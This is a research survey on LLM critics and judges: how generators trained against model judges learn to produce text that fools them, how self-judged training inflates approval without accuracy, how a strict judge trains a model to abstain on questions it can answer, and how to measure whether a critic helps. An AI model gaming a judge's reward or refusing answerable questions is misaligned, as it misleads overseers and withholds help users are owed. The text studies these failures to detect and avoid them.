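Critiques may help most on problems that the generator never solves, which give GRPO nothing to learn from. In a pilot for *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), a model criticised its failed answers to four logic puzzles while it could see the correct derivations. It learned to solve two of three puzzles that it never solved with ordinary GRPO. The pilot was a single run, and the derivations supplied information that a critic wouldn't normally have.

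### Learning a critic's blind spots

ECHO and ICRL reward the agent for the result of the task, so a false critique is rewarded only if it happens to help. The risk of rewarding mistakes is greater when a model's opinion decides the reward, as in the TAIScore loop, because the generator can learn to produce whatever that model wrongly approves of. A generator and critic that train together might also come to share a mistake that neither can correct. Tayal and colleagues make the related argument that self-correction degrades when the source of the critique shares the generator's blind spots.

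Researchers have measured the first problem using models that gave scores or verdicts, so their experiments don't show how often written critiques cause it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about its answers to school arithmetic problems. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the approval rate hardly changed, so the model's own verdicts had caused the rise.

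Accuracy was so low because Zhou had the model answer without its usual reasoning. This exaggerates the problem compared with normal use, because the gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. With reasoning, the model was right about 84% of the time before training, and the gap was only 8.6 points. The result is most relevant to tasks that the generator usually gets wrong.

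Using models from other companies didn't solve the problem. After training, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 57% of the wrong answers, up from 48%, and Gemma-3-12B accepted 92%, up from 76%. Zhou then rewarded only answers that Qwen, Llama and Gemma all accepted. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it was told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. This requirement helps only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge less reliable.

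A judge that rejects correct answers can also train a generator to avoid questions it can answer. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The intended reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for an abstention, with another model judging correctness. The training questions included 12 about capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama abstained on 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before, including Rome for the Roman Empire. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had abstained on.

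In another test, they changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. Llama refused to answer 5% of the questions about capitals of former states when the grader accepted all 12, and 90% when it rejected them all. The problem was barely visible in Llama's overall accuracy and abstention rate. A majority vote of five judges still removed at least 85% of the category, because the judges rejected the same answers.

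Isolated mistakes by the judge did much less damage. If the judge accepted one wrong answer, the model usually memorised that answer without making similar errors elsewhere. By analogy, a critic that objects to a whole kind of sound work may do more harm in training than one that makes more errors at random.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a flaw only if the generator sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it, so a developer should examine both models before training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that, within one model family, generators learned to exploit weaker judges faster than stronger ones. Stronger judges can still be exploited. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), generators trained with reasoning judges got high scores partly by writing text that fooled judges, and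 the same tricks worked on a widely used benchmark.

Updating the critic during training can help. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) used a critic of the older kind, which estimates success as a number. When the critic was frozen, its estimates kept rising while the generator's true success rate during training fell from 78% to 0%. Refitting the critic after every update, on the generator's latest attempts, kept its estimates realistic. That critic learned from whether the attempts had really succeeded, whereas the critic in the TAIScore loop learns from gpt-oss-120B, which never changes. Updating the TAIScore critic therefore keeps it suited to the generator but doesn't protect against errors in gpt-oss-120B's judgement.

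## Testing whether a critic helps or harms

A critic that spots errors well can still make the generator worse, so a developer has to measure what happens to the generator's results. The basic test is to run the generator on the same tasks with and without the critic, and to sort the tasks into four groups:

| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without it | Still failed | Rescued |
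| Succeeds without it | Lost | Still solved |

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, turn these counts into a rule for deciding whether to use a critic. Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail without the critic, *r* the recovery rate and *d* the disruption rate. Subtracting the lost tasks from the rescued ones gives the formula used earlier for models that revise their own answers:

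change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The critic helps if this is above zero, which means that p × (r + d) has to exceed d:

p > d ÷ (r + d)

Tests with agents usually compare two separate runs instead of a draft and its revision, which makes *r* and *d* harder to interpret.

### A pilot with 50 tasks

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a small pilot to estimate the failure rate without the critic, the recovery rate and the disruption rate before using a critic widely. In their pilot, Qwen3-8B attempted 50 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld. It failed 89.3% of them without the critic, the recovery rate was about 12%, and the disruption rate was about 56%. The failure rate is above the threshold of 0.56 ÷ (0.12 + 0.56) = 82%, so the critic should help.

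In 1,000 such tasks, the agent would solve 107 and fail 893 without the critic. With the critic, it would solve about 107 of the tasks it would have failed, but fail about 60 of those it would have solved. The net gain is 47 tasks, or 4.7 percentage points. If the agent failed only 30% of its tasks without the critic and the critic's rates stayed the same, the agent would gain 36 tasks and lose 392, a drop of about 36 percentage points.

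The disruption rate, *d*, is the least reliable of these estimates. An agent with a 10.7% success rate solves about five of 50 tasks, so a single lost task changes *d* by 20 percentage points. The reported figures are consistent with three runs of the pilot, with 16 successes, nine of which the critic turned into failures. Even with 16 successes, *d* could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 77%. At this success rate, a developer would need about 280 attempts to see 30 successes.

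The pilot correctly predicted a gain in the full experiment but overestimated its size. On all 202 household tasks, the agent failed 94.2% of the time without the critic. At that failure rate, the pilot's rates would give a gain of about 8 points, but the best of four versions of the critic gained 2.8.

Some of the rescued and lost tasks have nothing to do with the critic, because an agent that attempts a task twice may succeed once and fail once. If an agent has a 10.7% chance of solving each task and the critic does nothing, the second run will appear to rescue 10.7% of the failures and lose 89.3% of the successes. For this agent, the rescued and lost tasks cancel out. But applying the same two rates to an agent that fails 30% of its tasks would predict a loss of 59 percentage points from a critic that does nothing.

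A developer should therefore run the agent twice without the critic and count how many task outcomes change between runs. *Steer, Don't Solve* reduced the effect of chance by starting each run with a critic from the same steps as the run without one, up to the first critique. Developers also shouldn't apply the measured rates to a different agent or kind of task.

### Accurate predictions and worse results

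The critic in *The Intervention Paradox* is a 0.6-billion-parameter model that predicts whether an agent's run will fail. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from past runs, each labelled with the run's final result. On new tasks, it separated failing from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.94.

When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the program either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning that it might lead to failure. The warning didn't say what was wrong. In each task, the agent had 15 actions and the program could intervene up to three times.

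The researchers tested both kinds of intervention with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, which made four versions. The table shows each agent's success rate without a critic, followed by the range of changes across the four versions, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 research questions) | 57.0%; −7.3 to −2.3 | 70.3%; −3.6 to 0 | 64.0%; −29.3 to −25.5 |
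| GAIA (30 assistant tasks) | 18.9%; −10.0 to −4.4 | 34.4%; −11.1 to −3.3 | 46.7%; −34.5 to −30.0 |
| ALFWorld (202 household tasks) | 5.8%; +1.1 to +2.8 | 14.7%; −1.3 to +1.1 | 16.1%; −0.8 to +0.5 |

MiniMax's losses are far too large to be due to chance. The evidence for the other two agents is weaker, since the GAIA test could reliably detect only changes of at least about 12 points, and the ALFWorld test only changes of at least about 4.

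On HotPotQA, MiniMax gave no answer to 46.1% of the questions with the critic, up from 3.3% without it. The critic's interventions led it to abandon one approach after another until it ran out of steps. In a similar run, the agent was asked which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. It had the right answer immediately, but the critic objected, so the agent started a search. The critic objected to the search as well, and the agent never submitted an answer.

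The critic's accuracy made little difference to these results. In one comparison, Qwen3-8B answered 51.0% of the HotPotQA questions correctly with the critic and 49.0% when the program intervened equally often but at random. Without intervention, it answered 57.0% correctly.

Vasudev and colleagues traced all the losses to interventions in the first two steps, and recommend waiting at least two steps before intervening. Early interventions can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen still scored only 53.0% when the program waited until after step 5 to intervene. On the household tasks, late interventions also removed the gain.

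Chance may explain some of the lost tasks too. In one run of 100 HotPotQA questions, the researchers found that Qwen failed 11 questions with the critic that it had solved without it, and solved seven that it had failed. They also calculated that always choosing the better of two runs without the critic would raise Qwen's success rate from 57% to 68%. Each of those runs therefore solves about 11 questions that the other fails, so rerunning Qwen without the critic would lose about as many questions as adding the critic did.

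The paper's totals for MiniMax are also inconsistent with its main results. The totals are 61 rescued tasks and 62 lost ones, a net loss of one task, but the main results show a drop of more than 25 points. The success rates are a better guide than the separate recovery and disruption rates.

### How far the pessimism extends

The researchers also estimated how much a perfect predictor could improve results on HotPotQA by counting only interventions in runs that would otherwise have failed. The gains were 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. They concluded that even at its best, this kind of critic can offer only limited gains.

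If no successes are lost, the ceiling is *p* × *r*. Qwen failed 43% of the questions (*p*) and recovered about 18% of those when the program undid an action (*r*), which gives the 7.7 points. The ceiling depends on how useful the intervention is, so a critic whose feedback rescued half the failures could gain more than 21 points.

Caddie, the advisor trained on task outcomes, raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on ALFWorld by about 26 points, from 23.8%. It must have turned at least 34% of the agent's failures into successes, compared with about 12% in the pilot, and the share would be higher if it also turned any successes into failures.

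These results don't show which difference between the two critics matters most. Caddie was trained on household tasks and on whether its advice helped, and it gave specific advice only when the agent requested it. None of this was true of the critic in *The Intervention Paradox*. The agents, tasks and step limits also differed, and neither paper tested both critics with the same agent. The low ceiling was therefore shown only for bare warnings and undone actions, though the arithmetic applies to any critic.

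Better critics can also help on one task and harm on another. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Kimi K3, with no special training as an advisor, raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on a shop's customer-service tasks from 50.3% to 59.7%, but lowered it on an airline's tasks from 74.4% to 62.5%. Agent-RRM, a critic trained on a teacher model's feedback, lowered the airline success rate to 49.4%.

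This fits the rule, since an agent that already does well has more successes to lose. But Kimi K3's advice also lowered the agent's success rate on web research from 48.8% to 41.8%, even though the agent failed about half of those tasks without help. When an agent fails often, a critic can help only if the agent can use its advice. In *Opera*, Mei and colleagues found that a nine-billion-parameter agent solved none of the 113 tasks on DeepSWE, with or without a strong critic, so its recovery rate was zero.

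Mei and colleagues designed *Opera* partly to avoid the harm Vasudev and colleagues found. The critic can let the agent continue without comment, and a second check rejects feedback that is unnecessary or unsupported by the evidence. The system also records separately whether the agent followed the advice and whether the problem went away. In one case, the agent added the check the critic suggested, but the required test still failed.

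### Comparisons that a test needs

A higher score with a critic can come from the critique, from an extra attempt or from chance. Separating these takes several comparisons:

| Compare the critic with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| No critic, run at least twice | The total effect, and how much results vary by chance |
| Revision without a critique | The effect of the critique beyond a second look |
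| The same critic before training | The effect of the training |
| Extra attempts at the same cost | Whether the money would be better spent on retries |
| The same critic with an unfamiliar generator | Whether it learned more than one generator's habits |

A critic can look far better than it is when there is no run without the critic for comparison. *Wink* (2026) reports that its system for correcting coding agents as they work had a recovery rate of 90.9% in runs with a single intervention. A language model read the next 15 steps to judge whether each agent had recovered. Some of those agents would have recovered anyway, and the figure doesn't cover agents that were on track until the system interrupted them. The 90.9% figure is therefore not the recovery rate in the rule.

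In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested whether models revise better with a critique than without one. The models revised meeting schedules, news summaries, logic puzzles and slow programs. Even critiques from a model with 0.6 billion parameters raised scores by 4.6 to 11.1 points more than revision alone.

Switching to a 32-billion-parameter critic made much less difference than using a larger model for the revision. In one schedule, the small critic flagged a meeting that was 15 minutes too short. The large critic also flagged another meeting that fell outside the person's available hours.

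A stricter version of this test gives the generator a critique of some other answer. If that works as well as a critique of its own answer, the content of the critique doesn't matter. In the creative-writing experiments described earlier, a mismatched critique was slightly worse than none.

Comparing a trained critic with an untrained one matters because the untrained critic can produce much of the gain, as it did for GLM-4.7-Flash in *Steer, Don't Solve*.

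Retries are the comparison that papers most often leave out, and the main experiments with Caddie don't include it. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks at 10 cents per attempt, and a critic raises this to 60% but doubles the cost. Two attempts without the critic also cost 20 cents, and at least one succeeds 64% of the time if the attempts are independent. For larger budgets, a developer can compare the two options with this measure:

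value for money = −ln(chance of failure) ÷ cost per attempt

With costs in dollars, this measure is 5.1 for the agent alone and 4.6 with the critic, so retries give better results for the money. Dong and Shigida derive the same criterion in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026). On 216 competitive programming problems, they found that independent attempts gave better results for the money than an agent that worked on its solution over many steps. However, they compared retries with agents rather than with critics, and programming contests suit retries because a judge identifies the correct program.

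Without such a judge, someone has to choose among the attempts. Vasudev and colleagues found that always choosing the better of two runs would have raised their agents' HotPotQA scores by 6.7 to 11 points, more than perfectly timed interventions would have. They found no reliable way to make that choice, but they tested only 19 questions on which two runs disagreed. A fair comparison should use a selection method that will also be available in daily use.

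*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) describes models that propose patterns to explain chess and Go positions. With about the same number of tokens, three of four models did better when they saw the results of their earlier proposals than when they made each proposal independently. This feedback came from running the proposals, not from a critic, so the result doesn't show that a critic's opinion would help as much.

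### Scoring critiques by the corrections they produce

Judging critiques directly takes less work than running all these comparisons, but it can lead to different conclusions. *CriticBench* (2024) scores a critic by how well it identifies wrong answers. For *RealCritic*, people read critiques from this benchmark and found that about a third of those with the right verdict were of low quality. They also found that 14.6% of all the critiques were good despite the wrong verdict.

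*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a model criticise a solution and then correct it, and scores the critique by whether the corrected answer is right. The benchmark has 2,093 solutions to mathematics and multiple-choice problems, about half of them wrong, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50%.

Qwen2.5-72B-Math solved the most problems alone (67.6%), but scored only 58.7% when correcting other models' solutions. OpenAI's o1-mini was the best critic of the six models, scoring 65.6%, and solved 59.3% alone. That solo score may be too low, because on one set of college problems o1-mini's score rose from 20.1% to 44.1% after self-critique, which suggests a problem with the way it gave its first answers.

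In *RealCritic*, the same model writes the critique and the correction, so a high score may reflect skill at solving the problem again. Half the solutions it critiques are right and half are wrong, which also favours critics that intervene a lot. A critic that repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones would score 60%, ten points above doing nothing. The same critic would lower accuracy by two points if the generator were right 80% of the time.

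Critiques with similar ratings can also differ greatly in usefulness. In *CriticEval* (2024), InternLM2-20B revised answers using feedback from different sources. Its own feedback was rated 7.53 out of 10 and led to a correction score of 10.3, while human feedback was rated 8.00 and led to a score of 50.5. The ratings put the sources in the right order, but they differed by less than half a point while the correction scores differed about fivefold.

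A critic that gives better verdicts or critiques sometimes doesn't help the generator more. In *RefCritic*, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model as a critic, which raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 71.5% to 78.9%, but the accuracy of answers revised with its critiques fell slightly, from 52.1% to 51.4%. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, larger critics wrote critiques with higher ratings, but the generators didn't reliably follow these critiques more closely than smaller critics' critiques.

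Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, apply the same idea to code review. Their benchmark, c-CRAB, contains 184 proposed code changes and 234 comments from human reviewers. The researchers turned each comment into a test that fails on the original code and passes once someone fixes the problem. A tool reviews the change, a coding agent revises the code using the review, and the tests show whether the revision fixed what the human reviewer had noticed. The researchers also rated 92 of the tools' comments by hand, from six of the changes:

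| Tool | Comments per change | Tests passed | Comments rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% | 31 of 40 (78%) |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% | 7 of 8 (88%) |

Claude Code scored highest on the tests and lowest on the ratings. The samples of rated comments are small, but the two measures also differ. A tool that writes more comments has more chances to mention what the human noticed, and useless comments don't lower its test score. Claude Code wrote about 18 comments for every test that passed, compared with about seven for Codex.

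The tests can also be too narrow. Of the 234 tests, 192 check the text of the code instead of running it, and some of these accept only one solution. In one case, a human reviewer wanted a database field with no length limit. Claude Code pointed out that the existing limit was too short but suggested a longer one, so the revised code failed the test. On the 42 tests that run the code, Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent each passed 38.1%. Most of Claude Code's lead therefore comes from tests that may partly measure agreement with the human reviewer's preferred fix.

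Two benchmarks from November 2026 evaluate review comments without having an agent revise the code. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of known defects that a tool finds and the share of its comments that a developer could act on. The best tools found about a third of the defects. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the developers who wrote a code change should judge the review, since they decide what to fix. Their judgments measure whether a review is useful to its readers, not whether it is correct. For a critic whose feedback goes straight to a coding agent, the more direct test is to run the agent with and without the critic.
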